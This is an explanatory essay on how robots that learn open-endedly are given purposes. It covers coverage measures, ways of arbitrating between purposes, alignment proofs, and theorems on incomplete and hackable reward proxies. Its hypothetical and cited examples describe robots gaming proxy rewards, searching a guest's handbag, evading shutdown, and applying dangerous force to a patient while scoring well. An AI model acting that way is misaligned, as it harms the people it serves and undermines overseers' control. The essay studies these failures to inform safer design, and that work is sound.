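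How much competence the robot needs depends on what its owner wants. Sometimes one satisfactory result is enough, as when the owner wants the battery charged and doesn't care which socket the robot uses. Formally, the robot must be able to reach at least one state in the goal with competence above some threshold. Competence can be defined, for example, as the probability of success within one trial. At other times the owner wants the robot to master every result in a class, because the specific request will come later. An owner who says "learn to handle fruit" on Monday may ask on Friday for six apples in a particular bowl.

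For the second case, Baldassarre and colleagues propose a coverage measure:

$$\text{coverage}(\theta) = \frac{\int \mathbf{1}[o \in O^G]\; c_\theta(o)\; do}{\int \mathbf{1}[o \in O^G]\; do}$$

The robot goal is $O^G$, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}[o \in O^G]$ is 1 for observations inside the goal and 0 for all others. A robot with controller parameters $\theta$ has competence $c_\theta(o)$, which lies between 0 and 1. When the goal contains a finite number of states and each looks different to the robot, coverage is the average competence across them.

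Suppose the purpose is to have between one and ten apples in the basket, so the goal has ten states. After some practice, the robot succeeds 90% of the time with one to four apples and 50% of the time with five to seven, and it always fails with eight or more. Its coverage is

$$\frac{4 \times 0.9 + 3 \times 0.5 + 3 \times 0}{10} = \frac{5.1}{10} = 0.51$$

With a competence threshold of 0.8, the robot already satisfies the owner who needs one good result, so it could stop practising. It doesn't yet satisfy the owner who needs every result, because six of the ten states are below the threshold. Meeting that owner's requirement would take much more exploration, which would give the robot more chances to learn something unwanted.

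Suppose the same robot also learns to open a handbag every time it tries. The open handbag is outside the goal, so the indicator is 0 and the new skill adds nothing to the top or bottom of the fraction. Coverage stays at 0.51, as it would if the robot learned to sweep the fruit onto the floor. This improves on averaging over every possible goal in the environment, which raised the robot's score for both skills. But coverage still doesn't penalize the robot for what it learns outside the goal.

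Coverage can even reward the unwanted skill. If the kitchen has nine loose apples and the tenth is in somebody's lunch bag, learning to take it from the bag raises the robot's competence at the ten-apple state, and therefore its coverage. Coverage depends only on where the apples end up, not on how the robot got them there.

The robot's memory is even harder to include. A domain consists of the environment and the robot's body, so two kitchens can be in the same state even if only one of their robots has stored a picture of the letters. The framework's knowledge needs suggest a way around this, because a need to possess fruit images already refers to what the robot has stored. A designer could presumably define a need not to possess certain images similarly, though coverage of the fruit goal would still not depend on it.

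### Choosing between purposes

A robot with a mission to clean, a battery to charge and an instruction not to damage anything can't always serve all of them at once. Baldassarre and colleagues discuss a strict hierarchy, in which the robot has to satisfy the more important purposes, fully or up to a threshold, before the others influence its behaviour. They suggest this for safety and ethical purposes. A softer approach multiplies the utility of each purpose by a priority. Adding up the results gives a weighted sum:

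$$U(s) = \sum_i w_i\, u_i(s)$$

The third method is the softmax rule that GRAIL uses to choose between goals. The robot picks one purpose to pursue at random, and is more likely to pick one with a higher priority.

In a weighted sum, a large enough gain for a lower-priority purpose can make up for a loss to a higher-priority one, which a strict hierarchy doesn't allow. Razzaq, Theurkauf and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* that when the quantities vary continuously, no single score can represent a strict priority order, so even a very large weight doesn't turn the sum into a hierarchy.

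The standard argument for results of this kind is by contradiction. Suppose a score $v(x,y)$ ranked every combination of safety $x$ and task success $y$, both between 0 and 1, with safety strictly first. For each level of safety, $v(x,1)$ would be greater than $v(x,0)$, and the gap between them would contain a fraction, as every gap on the number line does. Gaps for different safety levels couldn't overlap, because anything at the higher level would outrank everything at the lower one. Each real number between 0 and 1 would therefore have its own fraction. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so no such score exists.

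Because a robot's sensors have limited precision, weights can reproduce a strict hierarchy of purposes. If the robot measures safety in steps of 0.01 and task success lies between 0 and 1, a weight of 101 on safety reproduces the hierarchy exactly, since one step of safety is worth 1.01, more than the whole range of task success. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) lists other conditions under which equivalent weights exist, including purposes that are simply satisfied or not. For a yes-or-no safety purpose, a weight of 2 is enough.

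The problem returns when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the robot can either stay where it is, which is certainly safe but achieves nothing, or do the whole task with a 1% risk of an unsafe outcome. With a weight of 2 on safety, staying put scores 2 and doing the task scores about $0.99 \times 2 + 1 = 2.98$, so the robot takes the risk. A weight just above 100 would stop it, but the robot would still accept a risk of 0.1%, and for any weight the designer picks, some risk is small enough for the robot to accept. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) state a strict priority on safety as an axiom called "Safety First". Under this axiom, any chance of the critically unsafe outcome, however small, makes an option worse than every option without that chance. They show that preferences of this kind need two numbers, which the robot compares in order, using the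 second only when the first is tied. In their example of a four-step plan, the robot gives up a high reward in one position because the way to it is riskier. In another position both directions are equally risky, so it goes for the reward.

The axiom would be impractical in a kitchen. Almost any movement near a shelf of glasses adds a tiny risk of breaking one, so a robot that put "do not break things" strictly first would stay on its charger, and its mission would affect only its choice between equally safe actions. The threshold in Baldassarre and colleagues' hierarchy avoids this problem, as does the tolerance that Razzaq and colleagues introduce, which treats costs as equal when they differ by less than an amount the user chooses. With either method, however, the robot can take all the permitted risk for a slightly better result.

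A strict priority order makes more sense for an instruction that the robot can obey completely. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) recommend one for shutdown in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. They argue that if evading a shutdown command is never to be permissible, its disutility must be infinitely large compared with any benefit from the task. A strict order, unlike ordinary weights, meets this requirement.

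Weighted sums can also miss sensible compromises. Suppose a robot has three plans for an afternoon. One sorts all the fruit but drains the battery, with utilities of 1 and 0. Another keeps the battery full but sorts nothing, with utilities of 0 and 1. The third gets 0.45 on both. If the weights add up to 1, the third plan always scores 0.45, while the better of the other two scores at least 0.5. No choice of weights selects the compromise, even though neither of the other plans beats it on both counts. Razzaq and colleagues note that taking a weighted maximum of the costs can reach such compromises, but that it is hard to predict which weights will produce which compromise.

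Softmax is excellent for focusing what a robot learns but poor for enforcing a prohibition, such as keeping out of a handbag, mainly because every purpose keeps some chance of being ignored. If the priorities themselves are the scores and the temperature is 1, a prohibition with priority 10 loses to a mission with priority 2 about once in 3,000 choices. A robot that makes 2,000 such choices has roughly an even chance of ignoring the prohibition at least once.

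### By day and by night

Baldassarre and colleagues illustrate their framework with a hypothetical robot that has an energy need, a social need and room for one mission. It moves between two simple domains, each with a person and a battery charger. They chose the robot's movements by hand to show which utilities each movement would produce, and did not run the scenario as an experiment.

At the charger, the robot's energy utility is 1 minus its battery level, so a battery at 0.3 gives a utility of 0.7. Away from the charger, the energy utility is zero. The user's mission for the robot is to visit people during the day, and each daytime visit gives a mission utility of 1. A visit at night brings neither reward nor penalty, so the robot in the story still approaches people who are asleep.

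Baldassarre and colleagues recommend adapting to such circumstances by changing the priorities of purposes, not their utilities. For example, the mission might have priority 10 and the battery 2, and at night the owner might lower the mission to 5 so that the robot will recharge. In a weighted sum that leaves out the social need, recharging is worth at most $2 \times 1 = 2$, when the battery is empty.

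| Utility available from the mission | Visit, priority 10 | Visit, priority 5 | Recharge, empty battery | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 2 | None: the robot visits |
| 0.3 | 3 | 1.5 | 2 | The robot switches to recharging |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | None: the robot recharges |

If a visit still has its full utility, the change alone does not make the robot recharge. Even with an empty battery, the mission's priority would have to fall below 2, and with a half-full battery below 1. If the mission is limited to daytime, a visit at night has a utility of 0, and the robot recharges at either priority. With an empty battery, the change makes a difference only if the mission's utility is between 0.2 and 0.4, as it might be when the robot has only a 30% chance of finding anybody.

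Under a strict hierarchy, the change would have no effect, because the mission still ranks above the battery. Under softmax at a temperature of 1, it would raise the chance of choosing the battery from about 0.03% to 4.7%, so the robot would recharge now and then. The same two priorities therefore lead to quite different behavior overnight depending on the method of arbitration, and an owner who adjusts them without knowing the method is largely guessing.

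A little evidence on this comes from a real robot. In *An Autonomous Drive Balancing Strategy for the Design of Purpose*, Romero, Bellas and Duro (2021) gave a Baxter robot three drives, which concerned assembling blocks, getting a supervisor's approval, and energy. Each drive was a number indicating how far a purpose was from being satisfied. All three began with a weight of 0.5, and the robot could try new weights every 500 time steps over 40 trials. Halfway through, the task changed from assembling parts to assembling them and showing them to the supervisor. Romero and colleagues concluded that the relative order of the weights determined how well the robot worked, and that their absolute values did not. If so, changing the weights from 10 and 2 to 5 and 2 would make no difference. But each of their drives was either satisfied or not. The middle row of the table shows that with graded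 utilities, the size of a weight can matter even when the order stays the same.

In that experiment, the robot started with the designer's weights and revised them to improve its performance. This is convenient for balancing assembly against energy, but it would suit a prohibition poorly, since the robot might lower the prohibition's weight if doing so improved performance.

In the hypothetical scenario, the user finally discourages night visits by adding a purpose instead of adjusting a priority. This works because it changes the value of the visit itself. Visiting a person at night now has a utility of −10 and recharging at night earns up to 1, so a robot that does both gets at most −9.

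If this robot also had a small need for novelty, with a priority of 0.1, it would explore the house while the family slept. Once the battery was full and visits were off limits, the robot could do nothing more for its energy need or its mission until morning. Under a weighted sum, novelty alone would then determine its behavior, however low its priority.

### What a proof of alignment takes for granted

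One sufficient condition for triangular alignment follows directly from the definitions. Write $\psi_r(s)$ for the point in the robot's mission space that corresponds to state $s$. Suppose that for every state in the domain,

$$f(\psi_r(s)) = \psi_h(s)$$

so the robot's description of the state, once translated, matches the person's. Because a mission inherits its utilities through $f$, it follows that $u_r(\psi_r(s)) = u_h(f(\psi_r(s))) = u_h(\psi_h(s))$. Person and robot give every state the same utility, and so their goals contain the same states.

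The proof takes one line because its assumptions already contain nearly all of the conclusion. The robot that sorts by colour violates the condition because its mission space doesn't distinguish a green apple from a green pear. Checking the condition requires knowing $\psi_h$ and $u_h$, which exist only in a person's head, if they exist at all. A proof like this shows that the robot would be aligned if it had copied the person's utilities correctly, but it doesn't show whether the robot has done so.

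In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) looked for a short test of alignment. They define a robot as exactly aligned if its policy is optimal under the human's reward function. They prove that an efficient and exact test exists if the human can write down that function, the robot acts rationally under its own reward function, and both functions are weighted sums of the same known features. The tester must also be able to ask about the robot's rewards or values, or about its preferences between courses of action. Watching the robot act is not enough for exact verification, partly because a robot with a reward of zero everywhere is indifferent between all its actions, so it might behave perfectly throughout the test and do something else afterwards.

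Few owners could write down their utilities for every arrangement of a kitchen, so the robot would have to learn them from what people choose. Benavoli and colleagues study this as a game in which only the human knows the utility function. They prove that if the human is fully rational, the robot always has reason to stay under supervision. If the human makes mistakes, the robot will stay under supervision only if it represents its own uncertainty about what the human wants. In the purpose framework, $u_h$ assigns a single number to each point and the mission copies it with no measure of uncertainty, so a robot that learned the wrong number would act on it with full confidence.

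Choices can also mislead when the person has no settled preference. Suppose a robot asks its owner whether it should work faster or more quietly, and the owner can't rank the two. If forced to answer, they may choose speed on Monday and quiet on Tuesday. Benavoli and colleagues prove that someone in this position will look irrational to the robot, which then has less reason to defer to them. They propose letting people leave options unranked. *The Specification Trap* (2025) takes the objection further, arguing that a robot can be uncertain about which utility function a person has without considering that the person may not have one. This is a serious objection to using a single $u_h$ for everything somebody values, but it seems much less serious for sorting fruit, where most people could say which arrangements they would accept.

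A robot with nearly the right utilities may still not be nearly safe. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study an agent whose values differ from a person's in at most a fraction $\beta$ of the states of a finite world. They ask when such values could be catastrophic, in the sense that an agent pursuing them with ever greater power would end up in the states the person considers worst. If the person values some states more than others but considers none of them perfect, catastrophic values are possible exactly when

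$$\beta \geq \frac{1}{|X|}$$

where $|X|$ is the number of states. In a world with ten states, a single disagreement is enough. Their example is a railway junction with four possible settings, which the person values at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and, for the setting that causes a crash, 0. An agent could agree on the first three and value the crash at 1. The two would match on 75% of the states, and the agent would still steer for the crash. If the person considers $k$ states perfect and uses at least three different values overall, the threshold rises to $(k+1)/|X|$, because the agent must also undervalue every perfect state before it will pass them all up.

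This is a reason to be cautious about measuring triangular alignment by the share of states on which person and robot agree. The theorem shows that such a disagreement can be disastrous, but not how likely one is to arise in training. It also applies to an agent with unlimited power to bring about whatever it values most. A household robot that can't open the medicine cabinet won't do much harm by overvaluing what is inside, but open-ended learning is meant to keep expanding what the robot can do.

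## Why a written purpose leaves gaps

What a person wants exists only in that person's head, so a robot has to work from whatever somebody writes down. Suppose an owner asks for a robot to "tidy the toys", and the designer turns this into a reward of one point for every toy in the toy box. The owner would also hate it if the robot broke things or went through a guest's handbag, but nobody mentioned either. The reward is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want.

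Researchers have proved several theorems about what a reward can leave out and the harm that results. Most of them concern a robot that maximises a fixed reward, so they only partly apply to a robot that is still choosing what to learn.

### Purposes that step-by-step rewards cannot express

Even an owner who forgets nothing may be unable to turn a purpose into a reward. The usual kind of reward scores each step using only the current state, the action and the state that follows. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove that such a reward can't express some tasks. In one version of the problem, a task is a set of acceptable policies. A reward expresses the task if every acceptable policy earns the highest possible total and every other policy earns less. They assume a finite number of states and actions, and policies that don't act at random.

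One of their examples, retold with toys, shows why. A robot picks up toy cars and blocks one at a time and drops each into a red or a blue box. The owner wants the cars in one box and the blocks in the other, but doesn't mind which is which. The robot's state records only the toy in its hand. Write $V(\text{red}, \text{blue})$ for the total reward when the cars go into the red box and the blocks into the blue one, and similarly for the other combinations. Whatever rewards the designer picks,

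$$V(\text{red}, \text{blue}) + V(\text{blue}, \text{red}) = V(\text{red}, \text{red}) + V(\text{blue}, \text{blue})$$

because both sides add up the same four amounts: cars in red, cars in blue, blocks in red and blocks in blue. If both ways of sorting the toys earned more than both ways of mixing them, the left side would be larger than the right. So at least one way of mixing the toys must score as well as one of the ways of sorting them.

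The designer can easily fix this in two ways. One is to record in the state what each box already contains, so that the reward can favour putting objects of the same kind together. The other is to require cars to go in the red box, which is narrower than what the owner asked for but still acceptable. Other purposes need a similar record. For example, a reward for "knock before entering" can't work unless the state records whether the robot has knocked.

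Some of the published counterexamples are artificial. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) notes that one depends on what an agent would do in a state it never reaches. But Abel and colleagues also drew sets of acceptable policies at random in small environments, most with four states and three actions. Under nearly every condition they tried, rewards could not express some of the sets, and this happened more often when the acceptable policies differed more from one another.

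*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several reward signals together can always pick out a set of non-random policies. A robot that combines these signals into a weighted sum loses this advantage, because the sum is again a single reward for each step.

Abel and colleagues also show that even when a task can be expressed by a reward in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that expresses it in all of them. A designer who doesn't know which home the robot will enter may therefore be unable to write one suitable reward. This is an argument for keeping the purpose abstract and working out concrete goals in each home, as Baldassarre and colleagues propose.

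### What happens to the things left out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a robot whose proxy objective covers only some of the attributes a person values. More of any attribute is better for the person, but resources are limited, so increasing one eventually means reducing another. They prove that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it, spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy, and improve its score, so it would not yet have settled.

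For "tidy the toys", suppose the owner values tidiness $t$, care with fragile things $c$ and privacy $p$, none of which can fall below zero. Adapting an example that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give for content recommendation, let

$$U = t + c + p, \qquad t^2 + c^2 + p^2 \leq 75$$

where $U$ is the owner's utility and the second formula is the limit on resources. The robot's proxy is tidiness alone.

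| | Tidiness (the proxy) | Care | Privacy | Owner's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 5 | 7 | 13 |
| Later | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Later still | 7 | 5 | 1 | 13 |
| At the end | 8.7 | 0 | 0 | 8.7 |

The robot raises its proxy score by spending less time on each object and looking for toys in increasingly private places. The owner benefits at first, and around the second row would probably recommend the robot to friends. After that, the proxy score keeps rising while the owner's utility falls to well below its starting value.

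Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives conditions under which optimizing any incomplete proxy leads to a bad outcome. Roughly, sufficiently extreme states of the world must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one attribute the proxy omits must be able to fall so low that the loss outweighs the gains. The robot must also keep optimizing until its proxy is as high as possible.

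Tidying doesn't quite fit the last condition, because once every toy is in the box, the score can't rise and the robot has no further reason to be rough or nosy. A purpose about learning fits better, because the robot could nearly always handle some toy a little more reliably. A robot rewarded for its competence with toys could therefore go on sacrificing care and privacy for a long time.

In one remedy from the paper, the robot holds every unmentioned attribute constant, so any gain in the proxy is a real gain. In the example, this would leave the robot with nothing to do, because it is already using all its resources at the start. The robot would also have to protect things nobody has told it about. In the other remedy, the owner keeps revising the proxy to cover whatever they would currently gain most from. At the start that is tidiness, and when all three attributes reach 5, the owner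 should stop the robot. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such revisions lead to improvement if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often the owner checks on it.

This works well for clutter but badly for a handbag, which a robot can go through between two checks. The model also lets privacy rise from 1 back to 5 after a revision, but if the robot's owner has already seen a guest's letter, a revision can't undo that.

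### When a proxy can be exploited

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem needs a robot that pushes its proxy to the limit. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask whether any increase in the proxy, however small, could make things worse. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{but} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

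where $J$ is the total reward a policy can expect, either from the proxy or from the reward the person really has in mind.

A proxy reward can be incomplete without being hackable. In one example, an owner cares equally about three rooms, and the robot either cleans a room or leaves it. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom ignores the kitchen, but it never ranks a worse result above a better one. A reward for the attic alone ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which the owner would like better. Omissions are harmless here as long as the things left out, taken together, matter no more than any single thing the reward includes. Most owners would probably value a guest's privacy more than having one toy put in a box, so a reward that counts toys but omits privacy would not meet this condition.

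The safe cases also depend on the robot having a limited list of policies. Suppose fast tidying causes breakages that are as bad for the owner as leaving five toys untidied.

| Routine | Toys put away (the proxy) | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on the charger | 0 | 0 |
| Tidy gently | 4 | 4 |
| Tidy fast | 10 | 5 |
| Toss a coin each morning: charger or fast tidying | 5 | 2.5 |

The proxy ranks the first three routines in the same order as the owner does, so it is safe with only those three. Adding the coin toss makes the proxy hackable, because it ranks the coin toss above gentle tidying but the owner prefers gentle tidying.

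Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. It applies whenever the robot's possible policies include a region in which it can adjust all its action probabilities slightly in any direction. In that case, an unhackable proxy either gives every policy the same score, which makes it useless, or ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, so it simplifies nothing. The result still holds if we consider only policies that nearly maximise the proxy, or only those that rarely act at random.

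With a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy normally exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small oversight in this second theorem, which fails when the list is too simple. With only two policies, for example, a proxy can rank them as the owner does, reverse the owner's ranking, or tie them, and none of these is a useful simplification.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable proxy is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising deliberately flawed proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that hackability also doesn't indicate how bad the result would be. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a milder definition by Laidlaw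 and colleagues, in which a proxy that correlates with the true reward counts as hackable only if the best policy under the proxy is worse for the person than some reference policy. If the reference is gentle tidying and the alternatives are those in the table, the proxy is not hackable by this definition, because the robot would choose fast tidying, which the owner values at 5, compared with 4 for gentle tidying.

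### Why an explorer finds the gaps sooner

Suppose that two more toys are in a guest's handbag, and that the owner would count a search of the bag as a loss of 20. A robot that tidies fast and searches the bag puts away 12 toys, and the value to the owner is $12 - 5 - 20 = -13$. A robot with a fixed set of tidying routines never considers searching the bag. A curious robot may discover this option, and the proxy then ranks it first. The proxy now fails even the milder test, although the written purpose is unchanged.

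A robot that explores is likely to find such a gap much sooner than one that repeats a fixed routine. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of the different things a robot could try in a house would harm something its purpose leaves out. A routine of 20 actions picked at random has about an 18% chance of including a harmful one. The designer can check the routine by watching it once, because repeating it in the same surroundings adds no new actions. A robot that tries 500 different things has over a 99% chance of doing something harmful, and nobody can watch them all beforehand.

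In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. They study fixed objectives that score only outcomes, as the purpose framework's utilities do. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises such an objective tends to end in catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Simple or random behaviour is safe under the same conditions. Their example is a humanoid robot with an untrained controller, which would probably fall over and lie there. They also prove that limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount leads to valuable outcomes.

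The two conclusions are compatible because they concern different harms. Marklund and colleagues worry about outcomes that only a very competent agent could bring about, but a robot with little skill can still knock over a vase or record a letter someone has left open. Their argument becomes more relevant to an open-ended learning robot as its skills grow.

Exploration also affects a robot's world model, and errors in that model can do the same damage as errors in the reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines a model as exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that is actually better. The paper proves that this is essentially unavoidable for an imperfect model on broad sets of policies, even when the reward is exactly right. Here, limiting the robot to a finite set of policies doesn't guarantee that it avoids the problem. A robot that has never shoved anything breakable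 might predict that shoving a pile of toys against the wall is as good as carrying them one by one. More exploration would make the model more accurate, but the most direct way for the robot to correct this mistake is to shove the toys and break one.

### How well people write and check specifications

None of these theorems shows how often people write a bad reward. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning try to write a good one. The task was much simpler than tidying a house. A simulated agent moved around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another, and was supposed to be hungry for as few of its 200 steps as possible. It could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. Participants set the reward by choosing four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or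 not and thirsty or not.

Participants could have written a correct reward by giving the agent one point for every step without hunger and nothing otherwise. But 97% added further rewards or penalties to guide the agent, and 53% submitted a reward that failed in at least one layout of the grid. The share of rewards that worked fell from 83% when food and water were in neighbouring corners to 47% when they were in opposite corners.

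One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty, and 1 for being neither. This is a reasonable ranking of how pleasant the four conditions are, but when used as a reward, it makes the agent stand at the water and drink indefinitely, collecting 0.3 at nearly every step and never eating. Most participants (83%) ranked the states this way, while only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time.

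Designers usually find such mistakes by trial and error, but this can lead them to reject a reward that works better with some learning algorithms. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had rejected another that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. Outside the laboratory, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that all eight research teams that described how they designed their rewards had used trial and error.

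Checking a specification also seems hard. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested 62 adults on signal temporal logic, a notation for requirements over time such as "always stay out of this area" or "reach the flag before step 20". Each participant saw 30 specifications for a game of capture the flag on a grid. For each one, they had to decide whether every plan that satisfied it would win, some would lose, or no plan could satisfy it. They were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing evenly among the three answers would have given 33%.

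Participants tended to make the more dangerous kind of error. They were usually right about valid specifications, but when a specification allowed the robot to lose, they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may stop checking once they find one plan that wins. An owner makes the same mistake by reading "put the toys in the box" and picturing a robot doing it nicely.

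Translating the formulas into English did not significantly improve accuracy. The 13 participants who were familiar with formal methods tended to score better, but they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. All the participants were new to this task, so people who check specifications for a living might do better. The study is still a good reason not to treat a person's approval of a written purpose as strong evidence that the purpose is complete.

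Designers can now have a language model write a robot's reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a model writes a reward, a simulated robot trains on it, and the model revises it using feedback on the results. These rewards typically do far better on benchmarks than human-written ones. But of 67 policies trained on humanoid tasks, 9 scored above 75% on the benchmark's own reward, and raters judged all nine unnatural. Two hand-written controllers achieved comparable scores, one by hopping while facing backwards and the other by rocking on the spot, so the benchmark's reward was itself flawed.

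In a simulated care task, a robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. Both raters helped write the paper, so their ratings are weak evidence, but the force was measured. The paper suggests that the gap between high scores and natural behaviour will widen as these systems improve, unless designers include naturalness in the objective or the feedback.

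### Gaps between people

People often leave gaps in their instructions to one another, usually without disaster. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a robot's reward to a contract. A complete contract would specify what each party owes the other in every possible situation, and economists have long accepted that hardly anyone can write one. Even an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Such gaps remain because people can't foresee everything, thinking about unlikely cases takes effort, and courts can't verify some of the things that matter. They conclude that flawed rewards are as routine as incomplete contracts and "largely unavoidable".

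Their main example is a worker who moves boxes across a room for a fixed payment per box. One day a vase is in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks around it, because law and custom add an implied term that people don't smash each other's things. A worker who ignored this might have to pay for the vase, lose the job or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded for moving boxes has no implied terms, so it knocks the vase over if the vase is on the quickest route.

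Adding "don't break vases" to the reward would not solve the general problem. The boxes might contain medical equipment that patients urgently need, in which case the vase hardly matters, or the vase might be sacred to those patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want the robot to be able to work out what the surrounding community would expect, as the worker does, rather than have a fixed list of norms built in. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes, more narrowly, that the robot treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted.

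The economics of contracts also suggests an easier precaution. When a job has one part that is easy to measure and another that isn't, a strong incentive for the first draws effort away from the second. This is why it may be better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to base their pay on pupils' test scores. If a designer can count toys but can't measure privacy, it may help to reward the robot less for tidying, or to give no further reward beyond a certain point.

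The comparison with contracts explains why purposes have gaps better than it explains how a robot could fill them. Shame and the threat of dismissal don't work on a robot, so a designer would have to build some substitute. Learning local rules by observation also raises a privacy problem. For example, families differ on whether a child may fetch sweets from a parent's bag, and a robot would have to watch a family closely to learn its rule.

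### What applies to a robot that gathers knowledge

A defender of stated purposes could object that these theorems are about maximising a fixed reward, whereas an open-ended learning robot keeps changing its goals and stops long before it has maximised anything. This objection is stronger against some of the results than others.

It works best against the limits on expressing a purpose. Purposes can refer to whole states of the world, and a robot can keep a record of what it has done, so many tasks that otherwise couldn't be expressed become expressible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem applies when the robot keeps pursuing one incomplete measure for a long time. It still applies if the robot changes goals but chooses them all by the same measure. A robot that picks its goals to increase its competence with toys is pursuing one incomplete measure, even if it practises with a ball in the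 morning and a puzzle in the afternoon.

The theorem on hackable proxies carries over to robots most directly. Many exploring robots keep a small chance of taking any available action, and the theorem applies to sets of such policies. A designer of such a robot should assume that its proxy can be exploited, though the theorem can't be used to estimate how soon the robot would do so. The theorem would not apply if the robot were restricted to a short list of approved routines, but that would also end open-ended learning.

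The three theorems, like the formula for open-ended learning, do not cover what the robot does while exploring. A robot that opens a handbag once, finds no toys and never opens one again may have learned the right policy, but it has still seen what was in the bag.

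## Telling the robot its purpose in words

Nearly all owners can say what they want from a robot, even though few could write a reward for it. The European project PILLAR-Robots studied language, alongside visual examples, as a way to give robots a purpose, according to CORDIS's *Purposeful Intrinsically motivated Lifelong Learning Autonomous Robots*. *The Autonomy-Alignment Problem in Open-Ended Learning Robots* (2024) notes that language lets the person and the robot hold the purpose in the same words, but that it is also ambiguous and partly subjective. For example, "Place the apples where they belong" is clear only to someone who already knows where that is.

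### From a sentence to a set of drives

*From Language to Drives* (Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro, 2026) describes a system that turns such a sentence into numbers a learning robot can use. Language models translate the sentence but don't control the robot, which still finds its own goals and learns its own skills. The numbers determine which results are worth pursuing.

The owner types or speaks a request and can add a picture of the result they want. One model turns speech into text, and another describes the picture and guesses at the owner's intention. A third model, given a description of the robot and a list of what it can sense, rewrites the request as a clear paragraph. It asks about anything that seems unclear and revises the paragraph until the owner confirms it. If the robot can't do what the owner wants, the model tells them.

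The system then splits the paragraph into missions, each with a weight and a short label for a result. Finally, a language model writes a drive for each mission. The drive is a formula that should be zero only when the robot has fulfilled the mission and grow smoothly as the robot gets further from fulfilling it. Given a detailed text describing a red apple on the right of a table and a green one on the left, the system produced four missions. In the formulas, $x$ is an apple's position from left to right.

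| Mission | Weight | Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Red apple in hand | 0.2 | Zero when the gripper is closed and at the red apple |
| Red apple on the right side | 0.4 | $\max(0,\ 0.5 - x_{\text{red}})$ |
| Green apple in hand | 0.6 | Zero when the gripper is closed and at the green apple |
| Green apple on the left side | 0.8 | $\max(0,\ x_{\text{green}} - 0.5)$ |

Later missions have higher weights because the instructions to the model set them that way, to reflect the order of the task. A weight of 0.8 does not mean that a mission is twice as important as one weighted 0.4.

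### What the tests measured

Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues tested three purposes: arranging apples by colour, sorting cylinders by colour into baskets, and stacking cylinders from largest to smallest. They wrote 15 vague requests for each purpose and prepared nine pictures. The system processed the requests under four conditions, with or without a picture and with or without dialogue. The researchers also wrote an ideal description of each purpose and measured how close the system's final paragraph came to it.

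Their measure was cosine similarity. A language model converts each text into a long list of numbers, or vector, and the score compares the directions of the two vectors:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\, \lVert b \rVert}$$

A score of 1 means they point the same way. The original requests scored between 0.4 and 0.6. After dialogue, the scores were high and stable for all three purposes, whether or not the system had a picture. A picture without dialogue also raised the scores, significantly for two of the purposes, but they still fell short. With dialogue, the picture mainly saved time. The system averaged about 3 rounds of questions with a picture and 4.5 without one, and some requests without a picture took as many as 11.

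An expert then judged whether the missions and drives would work. Valid missions were more common after dialogue, so the researchers evaluated drives only for the conditions with dialogue. The drives were very good for sorting cylinders but invalid in 6 of the 15 stacking cases. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues attribute the invalid drives to ambiguity that remained in the paragraphs. Each dialogue ended only when the user confirmed the paragraph, so users had approved paragraphs that were still ambiguous.

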